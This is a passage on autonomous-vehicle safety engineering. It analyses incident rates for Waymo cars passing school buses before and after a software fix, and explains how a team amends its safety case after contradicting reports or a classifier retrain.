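The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents considerably, even though NHTSA observed that most of them came after it. Only 56 days passed between the first known event and the end of the installation, and another 354 passed before NHTSA opened its query. If reports had arrived at a constant rate throughout, 86% of them would have come after the fix. The fix did not eliminate the problem, however, unless the later incidents had other causes.

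Waymo's record since March is more encouraging. The period from the end of March to 9 November is about 220 days, or roughly 140 excluding the summer holidays, which is about long enough to support a claim that citations fell by 90%. However, later software changes may have caused the reduction, and the count depends on how often police issue citations. Comparing reports per thousand school bus encounters, from the cars' own logs, would give better evidence on both points.

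### Amending the safety case

When a report contradicts a claim in the safety case, the team should immediately mark the claim as unsupported and state which restriction protects the public in the meantime. It then has to determine whether the evidence was wrong, the conditions have changed or the argument was missing a claim. In the January case, an argument that the car stays behind a stopped bus would also need a claim that remote assistants answer correctly. The team could support that claim by measuring the assistants' error rate on recorded scenes, or remove the need for it by having the car wait whenever a stop arm might be extended.

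Retraining a sign classifier affects several parts of the safety argument. The team has to replace the test results, check whether the monitor's catch rate still holds, and update the estimate of how often cars meet signs outside the design domain. The team should label each piece of evidence with the software version it came from, so that an assessor can see which results belong to the version now on the road.
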